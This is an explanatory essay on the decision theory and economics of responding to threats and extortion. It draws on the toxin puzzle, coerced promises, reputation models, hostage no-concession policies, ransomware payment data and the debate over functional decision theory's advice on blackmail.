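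Gauthier argued in 1984 that a defender could rationally intend to retaliate because the intention would make an attack less likely. By 1994 he had changed his mind about threats, though he still thought people could rationally make sincere promises if they expected to be better off even after keeping them. If his later view is right, a rational threatener who would gain nothing by carrying out his threat can't sincerely intend to do so, and a target who could detect his intentions would know he was bluffing.

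MacIntosh thinks neither of Gauthier's theories makes promises or threats rational. He argues that agents should instead change what they care about. Someone in a prisoner's dilemma, for example, should come to care more about keeping promises than about her original goals, so that she will want to cooperate when the time comes. This resembles Pascal's advice to practise religion until one really believes. A threatener could do the same by learning to enjoy revenge.

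Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) shows why deciding to be sincere may not be enough. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, you will get the money before it is time to drink. You can keep the money even if you don't drink the toxin, so tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink it. Kavka concluded that a rational person who foresees this can't form the intention.

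Other philosophers think the money gives you a reason to become someone who would drink, and some think it would then be rational to drink. Chwang, in *On Coerced Promises*, takes no side, but points out that you can choose to intend to eat a sandwich for lunch, while you can't choose to believe that there is one on your desk. So Pascal's reader can't believe at will because he lacks evidence, whereas the person offered the toxin has trouble intending to drink it because she lacks a reason to drink.

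### Promises made at gunpoint

Chwang applies the puzzle to a mugger whose victim has no money on her. The mugger threatens to kill her now unless she promises to mail him some tomorrow. He is about to leave the country for good, so he can't threaten her again. (If he could, he would be forcing her to pay over several days, and the promise would add nothing.) Tomorrow she will have no reason to send the money. If Kavka is right, a rational victim who realises this can't promise sincerely.

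Chwang's main argument doesn't depend on whether the mugger can detect insincerity. A victim who wants to live will say "I promise" whether or not she means to pay, so the mugger learns almost nothing about her intentions from her words. He might learn something from her face if she is a terrible liar.

The shopkeeper's case shows why a victim might lie. Suppose her till is empty and the stranger, who is leaving the country, will accept a promise to mail him 1,000 dollars. If he believes her, he leaves the shop alone. She puts r at 12 per cent, so her expected loss is 2,400 dollars if she refuses or he doesn't believe her. Suppose he is as good at spotting lies as Bond and DePaulo's participants. If she promises honestly, there is a 61 per cent chance that he believes her and she pays, and a 39 per cent chance that he doesn't, so her expected cost is 1,546 dollars. She should lie, because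 he has only a 47 per cent chance of noticing, which reduces her expected cost to 1,128 dollars.

If he judged both honest and false promises correctly 90 per cent of the time, an honest promise would cost her 1,140 dollars on average and a false one 2,160. She would then do better to mean what she said, if she could.

A victim who promised to pay a mugger might still pay out of conscience. Chwang argues that she shouldn't feel bound, because a coerced promise creates no moral reason to keep it. Promises are valuable because they let people take on obligations voluntarily, and a victim at gunpoint isn't doing that. For the same reason, consent to surgery doesn't count if someone forced the patient to give it. David Owens disagrees. He thinks a child who promises to behave under threat of punishment is bound by that promise. Chwang replies that if the parents are entitled to punish the child,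 they are making him an offer, not coercing him. Whoever is right, some victims will feel bound by what they said. A mugger with nothing better to ask for may therefore still gain by demanding a promise, even though he would be foolish to rely on it.

The stranger's own promise to leave the shop alone isn't coerced, but it is hardly better evidence. Chwang gives the example of someone who will get 1,000 dollars today just for promising to house-sit next month. He has a reason to promise whether or not he means to do it. The stranger likewise has a reason to promise to spare the shop, since he wants the payment. He also lacks the reputation that a house-sitter usually has to protect, because he is anonymous, so his promise should do little to lower the shopkeeper's estimate of s.

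Some victims would be safer if they could make a coerced promise binding. Schelling's prisoner, for instance, could go free if he could bind himself not to inform on his kidnapper. Chwang considers this argument for enforcing coerced promises and replies that a mugger who knew the promise was worthless might walk away. Making an exception for victims in the greatest danger could also give muggers a reason to make worse threats.

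## Does refusing to pay prevent later threats?

Repeated demands can make refusing cheaper, even when paying would be better if there were only one demand. With r at 10 per cent and s at zero, the shopkeeper expects to lose 2,000 dollars if she refuses the stranger and 1,000 if she pays him once. If paying leads to two more demands and she pays those too, she loses 3,000 in total.

She can't know in advance how many demands will follow. Suppose each payment brings another demand with probability q, while a refusal ends the matter. If she always pays, she can expect to make 1/(1 − q) payments, so paying is better when

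C / (1 − q) < r × H

This holds if q is below 17 per cent when r is 6 per cent, below 50 per cent when r is 10 per cent, and below 90 per cent when r is 50 per cent. A badly frightened target should therefore pay even if she is fairly sure the threatener will return.

Later demands count against paying only if paying causes them. If two more letters would come whatever she did, paying all three demands would cost 3,000 dollars, while refusing all three would cost 6,000. At these odds, refusing makes sense only if it prevents later threats.

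In the 1790s, pirates from Algiers captured more than a dozen American ships, and Congress paid a million dollars to free them and their crews. According to an article in War on the Rocks, pirates from Tripoli then made their own demand, and over the next 20 years the pirates kidnapped another 700 Americans. Nobody knows how many they would have kidnapped if Congress had not paid.

### The chain-store paradox

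Other extortionists may also hear how the shopkeeper answered and use that to decide whether to threaten her. Reinhard Selten, whose rule about rational plans excluded the stranger's empty threat, used a similar case in 1978 to argue that it may be impossible to build a reputation for refusing.

His example was a chain store that faces local rivals, one town at a time. Each rival decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war. In the version that Kreps and Wilson analysed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), the chain gets 0 from sharing and −1 from fighting, and does best if the rival stays away. A rival gains from opening only if the chain shares.

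*Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, explains why a chain facing possible rivals in 20 towns can't deter later ones by fighting the first few. In the twentieth town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, whatever it did before. Every rival can work this out, so a price war in the nineteenth town would not affect the twentieth, and the chain shares in the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town, and so on back to the first. "Always fight, never enter" is a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't subgame perfect, because the chain would not want to fight if a rival did open.

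In the same way, if 20 extortionists were due to consider threatening the shopkeeper, one a year, before she retired, she would pay all 20.

This argument works only if everyone knows in advance which letter will be the last. Suppose instead that after each extortionist there is a probability δ of another. Suppose also that extortionists leave her alone until she first pays, and that all of them write after that. If r is 10 per cent, refusing a letter costs her 1,000 dollars more than paying, but saves her 1,000 dollars for each later extortionist. She can expect δ/(1 − δ) of them, so refusing is worthwhile when δ is above 50 per cent. But an arrangement in which every extortionist writes and she always pays is also stable, and this calculation doesn't show which of the two she will be in.

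### Slight doubt about the target

Kreps and Wilson found that deterrence can survive a known last round if rivals see a small chance that the chain is run by someone who would rather fight than share. An ordinary chain can then gain by acting like one that prefers to fight.

In the shopkeeper's case, suppose r is 7.5 per cent, so refusing a letter costs her 1,500 dollars, 500 more than paying. As in the earlier bluffing game, an extortionist gains 1,000 dollars if she pays and loses 250 if she refuses, so he writes only if he thinks there is at least a 20 per cent chance she will pay. Extortionists know she may be stubborn, meaning she would never pay anyone.

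An ordinary shopkeeper would pay the last extortionist, so he stays away only if he thinks there is more than an 80 per cent chance that she is stubborn. The second-last extortionist is easier to deter, because an ordinary shopkeeper might refuse him to look stubborn to the last one. If she always did this, a refusal would not be evidence that she is stubborn, so in equilibrium she does it just often enough that a refusal raises the last extortionist's estimate to 80 per cent. If the second-last extortionist starts out thinking there is a 64 per cent chance that she is stubborn, he has to add a 16 per cent chance that she is ordinary and will refuse anyway. The total chance of refusal is then 80 per cent, so he only breaks even by sending his letter.

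Each extra extortionist multiplies the threshold by 0.8:

| Extortionists still to come | Belief in her stubbornness that deters the next one |
|---|---|
| 1 | above 80% |
| 2 | above 64% |
| 5 | above 33% |
| 10 | above 11% |
| 20 | above 1.2% |

If the extortionists initially think there is a 2 per cent chance that the target is stubborn, only the first three of 20 are sure to leave her alone. If there are 100 extortionists, the first 83 are. In either case, the first to send a letter is the one who has 16 others after him, and she refuses him about 71 per cent of the time. If she pays, the later extortionists learn that she is ordinary rather than stubborn, so they all write and she pays them too.

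Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result in 1982 for companies that cut prices to ruin their competitors. In their model, this can be the most profitable strategy because it deters other companies from competing later. Critics had argued that it was irrational because the price cuts cost more than the company could gain from driving out one competitor.

Applying the result to threats depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that later extortionists find out what she did, but victims often keep quiet about letters like this. (What she should do if nobody will ever learn of her refusal is a separate problem.) The second is that extortionists lose something when she refuses. An extortionist who enjoyed the publicity of a refusal enough to make the letter worth sending would write even to a shopkeeper he knew to be stubborn.

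### Why kidnappers may not believe a pledge

A government is more like the chain store than a single shopkeeper is, because it expects many hostage crises and can announce a policy in advance. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked when a government would want to commit to never negotiating, and how much it should spend on making kidnappings fail.

While nobody is holding a hostage, a government loses nothing by pledging never to negotiate. Once somebody is, it has to weigh the harm of conceding, including the encouragement to later kidnappers, against the harm of refusing. The harm of refusing depends on who the hostages are, which the government can't know when it makes the pledge. If refusing turns out to be worse, it will be tempted to concede despite the pledge. Kidnappers who expect this may think a kidnapping is worth trying.

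Suppose a government has pledged not to concede but would give way for one hostage in ten, perhaps a child or a senior official. If kidnappers would get 5 million dollars from a concession and lose 200,000 from a failure, each attempt would earn them 320,000 dollars on average, so the pledge would not deter them. To deter them, the government would have to make conceding much harder for itself, or spend more on guards and rescues so that fewer attempts succeeded.

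In 1985 President Ronald Reagan said publicly that America would never make concessions to terrorists. But his administration secretly sold arms to Iran, expecting it to use its influence over the groups holding Americans in Lebanon, as Jenkins (2018) describes in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* As the arms arrived, the groups released individual hostages but also seized more people, which gave them a stock of hostages to trade.

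### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

The American policy grew almost by accident out of Richard Nixon's answer to a reporter's question. In March 1973 the Palestinian group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. Asked about this demand, Nixon said the United States would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard the news and murdered both men and a Belgian official within hours.

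The most favourable evidence for such policies comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They used a statistical model that treats kidnappings as random events arriving at some average rate, and looks for dates when the rate changed. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay ransoms. (The last two groups overlap, because eight of the ten are in the European Union.)

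Concessions to kidnappers encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26 to 57 per cent more between 1978 and 2013. According to Jenkins's summary, concessions raised the median rate of kidnappings by 80 per cent in the European Union after 2006, and by 72 per cent in the ten paying countries after 2008. Brandt and colleagues concluded that Britain and the United States had avoided a rise of 87 per cent by refusing to make concessions.

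But the groups were less different than their reputations suggest. These are the shares of kidnappings that ended in concessions, as Jenkins reports them:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries said to pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions for American hostages more often than for hostages from the countries said to pay. Some of those concessions came from other governments, and some from secret American deals over Lebanon. Even in the later period, the comparison is between concessions in about one case in ten and in one case in four, so it can't show what would happen if a country never conceded.

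The timing of the rise could also have other explanations. Jenkins notes that many of the later victims were in former French North Africa, where al-Qaeda's kidnappers could find Europeans more easily than Americans. If a group expands into a region with many European aid workers and engineers, both kidnappings and ransoms will go up, even if neither causes the other.

Jenkins, who had studied hostage crises for RAND since 1972, was much less impressed by the 1973 policy. He found no clear sign that it had reduced kidnappings of Americans. The database he used records 356 between 1970 and 2016, with 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s, 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. It also has 149 cases involving British citizens, 143 involving the French and 108 involving Germans, so the United States and Britain, which had the firmest policies, had the most cases.

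These counts are poor evidence that refusing fails. They aren't adjusted for how many people of each nationality were living in dangerous places, or for how much kidnappers disliked their governments' foreign policies. With about eight American cases a year, even a fairly large effect would be hard to see. We also can't tell from the counts how many Americans would have been kidnapped under a softer policy, which Brandt and colleagues tried to work out.

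Jenkins also doubts that the policy influences the kidnappers it is supposed to deter. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings, and most of them appear to have been criminal gangs who wanted cash and didn't care whether a government or a family paid. The American government has never stopped families and employers from paying ransoms. Other kidnappers wanted publicity or a concession from the local government, which they could get even if Washington refused to give them anything.

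Two further studies that Jenkins reviews found little sign that kidnappers select hostages by nationality. One of them, New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, counted 225 American, 148 Italian, 143 French and 137 British hostages since 2001, and attributed kidnappings mainly to instability in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen. If kidnappers take whichever foreigner they can reach, a country's refusal to pay won't do much to protect its citizens. But ransoms could make kidnapping more profitable and endanger foreigners of every nationality. Comparing countries would not reveal that effect, because kidnappings would rise for all of them.

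Experience in Latin America in the early 1970s points the same way. Brazil made concessions to kidnappers and Uruguay didn't, but kidnappings continued in both. Argentina's government refused, so the guerrillas turned to companies, which paid. Ransom demands there rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Uruguay's guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise a million dollars, while Argentina's could get that from one executive. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had fallen in all three countries, which RAND's researchers attributed mainly to the suppression of the groups responsible. (In Argentina this was part of a brutal campaign against all opposition to the military regime.)

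Jenkins admits his evidence is weak, but he thinks there is stronger evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusing deters it. Most of these cases fit that view. Argentina's companies probably attracted kidnappers by paying, and its government's refusal to pay seems to have moved the kidnappings elsewhere.

### What refusing does to the hostages

National policies seem to make more difference to hostages after their capture. Jenkins cites a 2015 study from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, which found that jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 32 per cent of their British ones, compared with 12 per cent of other Western hostages. New America reports that such groups freed 81 per cent of hostages from the European Union, but 33 per cent of the British and 25 per cent of the Americans.

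Hatred of the United States could explain part of the difference between these death rates, so they may not equal r and s. According to the West Point study, jihadists dislike France for similar reasons, yet French hostages are released at much higher rates. This comparison isn't decisive, though, because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan gave kidnappers extra reasons to kill Americans.

As a rough calculation, suppose kidnappers take 100 Americans under the present policy of refusing to pay and kill 47 of them. If paying led to 87 per cent more kidnappings, they would take 187, and fewer hostages would die only if the death rate fell below about 25 per cent. For paying to lower the rate that far, the refusal to pay would have to account for about five-eighths of the gap between 47 and 12 per cent. If it accounts for less of the gap, and hostility for more, refusing saves lives overall even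 though it makes each hostage less safe.

This calculation leaves out the suffering of the 87 extra hostages and anything the kidnappers do with the money. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47s it would buy. Some groups depend on ransoms more than others. According to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, ransoms made up at most an estimated 4 per cent of ISIS's income in 2014, whereas Jenkins describes them as a principal source of money for al-Qaeda's affiliates in North Africa and Yemen.

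### Paying a gang to delete stolen data

Ransomware provides better evidence on whether threateners keep their promises, because police have seen inside one of the largest gangs, LockBit. It supplied software to other criminals, called affiliates, who used it to lock and steal victims' data. According to the US Justice Department, affiliates kept 80 per cent of each ransom, and the gang's developer typically took the rest. Victims paid partly for a promise that the stolen data would be deleted.

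In February 2024 British police took control of LockBit's systems, and the National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* reported that some of the data on them belonged to victims who had paid. In May the agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* added that the gang had not routinely deleted data after payment, and that its tools for unlocking files had often failed. American prosecutors allege that LockBit's developer, Dmitry Khoroshev, kept the copies himself.

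These agencies want victims to stop paying, but they also had the gang's own files, which no victim had. The finding shows that LockBit's promises to delete data were very unreliable and that a victim who paid remained exposed to another demand. It doesn't give a figure for s, because the agencies haven't said what share of paying victims had data on the servers, and a gang that keeps a copy may never publish it.

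A gang with thousands of victims seems to have a good reason to avoid cheating that others can discover, such as publishing data after taking the money, since future victims will refuse to pay if it becomes known for cheating. But the gang can quietly keep a copy of the data without hurting its reputation, because other victims can't find out.

LockBit also seems to have cared about looking reliable in public. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, the gang apologised, gave the hospital the unlocking tool for free and said it had expelled the attacker. The National Crime Agency found that the attacker remained an affiliate, built 127 more attacks and negotiated with 50 victims.

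LockBit affiliates may have promised in good faith to delete victims' data. *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them?* (2024) reported in its headline that even the affiliates didn't know the data was still there. If so, a victim who correctly judged an affiliate to be sincere would still have been wrong to trust the deal.

The evidence is weaker on how often victims suffer another attack, whether from the same gang or a rival. Veeam, which sells backup software, reports that 69 per cent of organisations that paid a ransom said they had been attacked more than once. Paying may attract attackers, or organisations with weak security may be more likely both to pay and to be attacked again. We would need the figure for similar organisations that refused to pay to distinguish between these explanations.

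### Fewer victims pay, but some pay more

The best-known payment rates come from Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks and negotiate with attackers. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025* puts Coveware's rate for the third quarter of 2025 at 23 per cent, then a record low. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports another record low for the second quarter of 2026. Among victims whose attackers only stole data, 15 per cent paid.

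Those victims had the least to gain from paying. Someone who pays to have stolen data deleted can't check that it was, while someone who pays to unlock her files can at least test the key. Coveware has called paying to suppress stolen data almost useless, according to SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining*. But theft alone may also do less damage than losing access to every file, so distrust is probably only part of the reason.

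Other figures are much higher. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) says that 48 per cent of victims with locked files paid, close to the average of the previous four years. Sophos sells security software, and its figure leaves out victims whose data was stolen but not locked. Coveware's figure covers its own clients, who have hired specialists and may be better placed to refuse. Neither company has a random sample, so both figures can be accurate without showing how often victims in general pay.

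A lower payment rate doesn't necessarily make attacks unprofitable. In the third quarter of 2025, 23 per cent of Coveware's clients paid an average of 377,000 dollars, or about 87,000 dollars per attack. By the second quarter of 2026, the average payment had risen to 1.9 million dollars, according to Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026). Even if only 15 per cent of all victims had paid, the average attack would have brought in 285,000 dollars, more than three times the earlier figure. A few very large payments raised that average, so most attackers earned far less. Still, an attacker may accept many refusals for a chance at one of those payments.

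Refusals to pay evidently did not discourage people from becoming affiliates of the ransomware group LockBit. According to the group's records, 114 of its 194 affiliates appear never to have received a ransom, though they had paid thousands to join. Perhaps each hoped to be one of the successful ones.

Refusals may also change whom attackers target. Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) argues that shrinking profits are leading attackers to choose victims more carefully and pursue large companies that can afford large ransoms. The guerrillas in Argentina made a similar switch when the government would not pay. A small firm might be safer because other small firms refuse, while a large one gets more attention from attackers.

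### Banning payment

A law against paying could solve the problem with pledges, because it still makes conceding harder after the attack. Italy and Colombia both outlawed kidnap ransoms for a time. Jenkins says the bans had little apparent effect, and warns that such laws may drive negotiations underground and turn victims' families into criminals. Courts would also be reluctant to punish a parent for paying to save a child.

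Bans on ransomware payments have mostly applied to public bodies. North Carolina and Florida forbid theirs to pay, and in July 2025 the British government said it would do the same for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Sophos reported that 72 per cent of state and local government organisations paid, more than in any other sector, which gives some reason to start with them.

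A ban on paying that only some victims obey could leave them worse off. In the bluffing game, letters were worth sending as long as shopkeepers paid at least 20 per cent of them. If a ban cut payments from 60 per cent to 30, every bluffer would still write, and more shopkeepers would risk refusing a sincere threat. The ban would deter bluffers only if it cut payments below 20 per cent. Real extortionists have different costs, so some would give up sooner than others, but the first victims to obey a ban may gain very little protection.

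A ban also treats victims alike when their losses differ greatly. A law firm may survive the publication of its files, but Veeam cites research in which hospital death rates rose by 35 to 41 per cent during ransomware attacks. An exemption for hospitals would spare patients this danger, but attackers would then know which victims could still pay.

### Who bears the cost of a refusal

Suppose there are 100 similar shops in the city, and refusing one letter prevents three others that would have gone to shops chosen at random. With r at 10 per cent, refusing costs the shopkeeper an expected 1,000 dollars more than paying. The three prevented letters save shopkeepers 3,000 dollars, assuming they would have paid, but her own expected share is only 30 dollars. She will therefore pay if she cares only about her own money, whereas a company that owned all 100 shops would refuse.

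The owners could agree in advance to set up a fund that compensates anyone who suffers damage after refusing to pay. The expected cost is 2,000 dollars for each refusal, or 20 dollars per shop, and the threatened owner no longer risks 20,000 dollars of her own. The fund would have to check for false claims, and it might make owners careless about locks, but it would remove much of the conflict between her interests and those of the other owners.

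When a government refuses a ransom to protect future travellers, the hostage bears almost all the risk and cannot be compensated if killed, while the people who may benefit will never know it. Jenkins thinks governments should not pay ransoms, but he has helped private parties pay them and sees no contradiction. If private payments are allowed, families can still try to save their relatives, though every ransom they pay weakens whatever deterrence the government's refusal provides.

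Punishing kidnappers afterwards is easier on victims than expecting them to refuse payment. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms in ordinary criminal kidnappings, often with help from the FBI, yet such kidnappings are uncommon because the police usually catch the kidnappers. Jenkins considers arrests and the destruction of kidnapping gangs the strongest influence on the number of kidnappings. In the shopkeeper example, even if she were certain to pay, a one in four chance of an arrest that cost the stranger 5,000 dollars would be enough to make him lose money on average by sending the letter.

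## Should a target follow the policy it would have wanted to commit to?

Suppose this letter is the only one the shopkeeper will ever get, and nobody will learn how she answers it. Refusing then can't earn her a reputation or protect other shops. With r at 10 per cent and s at zero, refusing costs her an expected 1,000 dollars more than paying.

The shopkeeper may still have one reason to refuse. The stranger may have written to her because he expected her to pay. If so, he would have been less likely to write to a shopkeeper who would refuse even in secret. If she had been offered a way last week to bind herself to refusing, she might have been wise to take it. She made no such commitment, and the letter has now arrived. Should she act as though she had made one?

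### What three theories of choice recommend

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the target should choose the act with the best expected effects, given her situation. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a third view (FDT), under which she should choose as if settling the output of her decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts it.

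They compare an agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly, they will give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048. If the stranger predicted the shopkeeper's decision by modelling how she reasons, his prediction matches her decision for a similar reason.

All three theories tell her to maximise expected utility. They differ in what she should imagine changing when she imagines a different act:

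| Theory | What to maximise | What changes with the act |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | E(V) given x and do(a) | Only what the act causes |
| EDT | E(V) given x and a | Everything the act is evidence about |
| FDT | E(V) given do(F(x) = a) | Everything that depends on the output of her decision procedure |

Here x is what she has observed (the letter), a is an act, and E(V) is the expected utility. "Do" means setting something to a value and changing only what depends on it. F(x) is the output of her decision procedure given input x. Under FDT she doesn't treat the letter's arrival as settled, because the letter might never have come if that output had been different.

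If the stranger had sent the same letter to every shop in the street regardless of who would pay, the three theories would agree that she should pay. They disagree when something else, such as his prediction, matches her decision without being caused by it.

### A blackmailer who predicts her victim

In Yudkowsky and Soares's main example, a blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She writes a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are always right. The program notifies the victim when it starts, and the victim must then decide whether to pay.

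According to CDT, the victim should pay. The program is already running and nothing she does now can change that, so she will lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. EDT also favors paying, because she already knows the program is running, and learning that she was about to refuse would be much worse news than learning that she was about to pay.

Under FDT, the victim compares the results of her decision procedure's two possible outputs on getting the letter. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and starts the program, and she loses 1,000 dollars. If the output is "refuse", the blackmailer foresees this and doesn't start the program, so she loses nothing. Under FDT she should therefore refuse, even after she has received the letter.

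With a perfect predictor, a victim like this never gets the letter. The more interesting case is a blackmailer who sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. If she does so with probability e, a disposition to refuse costs e × 1,000,000 dollars on average, and a disposition to pay still costs 1,000. Refusing is the better disposition when e is below 0.1 per cent, which is C/H, the break-even probability again. Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09 per cent, at which refusing costs 900 dollars on average, so their agent refuses although she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. (They add that she would pay at 0.011 per cent, but refusing would then cost only 110 dollars. They presumably meant 0.11.)

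EDT can also lead someone to pay a person who isn't threatening anything. Suppose a homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her 1,000,000 dollars. An honest predictor who knows the truth writes to say that he sent the letter only because either the rumour is false and she will pay him 1,000 dollars, or the rumour is true and she won't. Given the letter, paying would be good news because it would mean that she has no termites, so under EDT she pays.

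Under CDT and FDT she refuses, because paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is p, people disposed to pay lose an average of p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 dollars, while people disposed to refuse lose an average of p × 1,000,000 dollars. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein had used a similar case against EDT in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), in which an artificial agent that trades shares faces a possible scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars.

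### Refusing when the letter has already come

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks FDT gives the wrong answer about blackmail. In his example, Stormy knows about an indiscretion of Donald's and can demand hush money. Exposing him would hurt her too, but she knows he would rather pay than be exposed.

Schwarz then supposes that you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once. You are certain you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing is useless as a signal. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, so even someone who follows FDT could get the demand. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. He considers it irrelevant that refusers rarely get such demands, because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" once you have received one.

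In this example, if ruin is as bad as losing 1,000,000 dollars, FDT favours refusing a one-dollar demand only when the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. If the blackmailer is less accurate, an FDT agent pays the dollar too. A commenter raised this kind of point in 2022, and Schwarz accepted that FDT's recommendation depends on how fallible the blackmailer is. But he replied that FDT still recommends refusing at some level of reliability short of perfection. He is right, so the objection stands, but it applies to far fewer blackmailers than "extremely reliable" suggests.

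A commenter called dxu on the discussion site LessWrong gave another reply to Schwarz. dxu argued that if a blackmailer predicts you by imagining you in detail, an imagined version of you also reads the letter and decides, and you might be that version. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real one, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. dxu's argument has some force if the blackmailer runs a simulation detailed enough to have experiences, but none if the stranger guessed from the look of the shop that its owner would pay.

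William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, bases a similar objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you know exactly what situation you are in and what each act will bring, you should choose the act with the best result. In his example, there are two open boxes. You can pay $100 to take Right, which is empty, or take Left for free. A predictor, now long dead, put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. You can see a bomb in Left, and she left a note explaining that she expected you to take Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict you again.

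According to FDT, you should take Left and burn to death. If you always take Left, you die once in a trillion trillion cases, while always taking Right costs about 100 dollars every time. Even if you value your life at 10 billion dollars, always taking Left costs a hundred-trillionth of a dollar on average. MacAskill thinks FDT's verdict here is less plausible than the worst advice of CDT or EDT.

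Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of the critique, defended the verdict. He pointed out that the story gives the predictor's error rate, which implies many other cases in which the box is safe. In his view, anyone who poses such a problem should say how agents come to be in it, and we should judge the agents by how well they do across all the cases that process produces. A shopkeeper who refuses does badly when a letter comes, but that is rare, and does well the rest of the time.

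MacAskill objected that judging by earlier probabilities would mean ignoring evidence. If you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then found you prefer hummus, you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answered that a policy can include a response to evidence. "Take whichever I turn out to like" is better than "take avocado", even by the probabilities you had before tasting either. The shopkeeper's policy can likewise be to pay in response to some letters and refuse others. The two sides disagree only about cases like blackmail, where how she would respond to a piece of evidence affects whether she gets it.

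### Acts and policies

Schwarz and his opponents agree about most of the facts. Once the letter has come, the target does better by paying than by refusing, but over a lifetime among good predictors, someone disposed to refuse does better than someone disposed to pay. Asking which theory makes people richer therefore doesn't help much, because the answer depends on whether we compare only people who have had the letter or include those who never get one.

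MacAskill argues that CDT could be the right standard for acts even if nobody should use it to make every decision. Similarly, checkmate wins a chess game, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows good rules about openings and the value of rooks. He suggests applying CDT separately to everything we can assess, including acts, characters and rules. On this "global" version, paying the blackmailer is the right act, and being someone who refuses is the right character to have.

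If the shopkeeper has the right character, she will refuse. MacAskill thinks her refusal would be wrong, even though she was right to acquire the disposition that led to it.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that followers of causal or evidential decision theory would pay for a chance to bind themselves to refuse before the blackmailer makes her prediction. They argue that if binding yourself is rational, it should also be rational to act predictably as though you had done so, without the trouble and expense. They also think it would be strange to hope that your daughter never learns the correct theory of rationality, for fear that she might do worse by following it.

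The argument from binding has a gap, however, because a refusal today can't change what the stranger predicted, whereas a commitment made last week could have. Some defenders of CDT therefore accept that it can be rational to want a commitment beforehand and to regret it afterwards. MacAskill replies that the best theory for the daughter depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that she followed something else. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair, since people are punished for how they decide and not for what they do, but concede that they can't yet define fairness precisely.

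Schwarz himself says that neither side can prove its judgement about the one-dollar demand from neutral premises. That seems right, because anyone who counts the threats that refusers avoid is already assuming that policies matter rather than individual acts, and anyone who sets those threats aside is assuming the reverse.

### How accurate the stranger has to be

Even a target who accepts the case for following such a policy should refuse only if the threatener predicts her well enough. Suppose she loses 1 if she pays, 9 if she refuses (because the threatener always carries out his threat), and nothing if she isn't threatened. The threatener predicts her correctly with probability a, whether she is disposed to pay or to refuse, and he threatens her only if he predicts that she will pay.

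If she is disposed to pay, she gets a threat with probability a and loses 1, so her average loss is a. If she is disposed to refuse, she gets a threat only when he is wrong, so her average loss is 9 × (1 − a). Refusing is the better policy when

9 × (1 − a) < a

which means that a has to exceed 0.9.

| Accuracy (a) | Average loss if disposed to pay | Average loss if disposed to refuse |
|---|---|---|
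| 50% | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.09 |

In general, refusing is the shopkeeper's better policy only if a exceeds H/(H + C). If the stranger were certain to wreck the shop after a refusal, he would have to be right more than 95 per cent of the time for refusing to be better.

But she doubts that he would carry out the threat, which lowers the accuracy required. If r is 10 per cent, a refusal costs her 2,000 dollars on average instead of 20,000, so the accuracy a only has to exceed two-thirds. If r is 6 per cent, it has to exceed about 55 per cent. A policy of refusing is therefore easiest to justify against threats that are probably bluffs.

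Two-thirds accuracy is still a lot to expect of a stranger. In the experiments on cooperation described earlier, people who had talked face to face could predict each other with roughly 60 per cent accuracy, and this man may never have met her.

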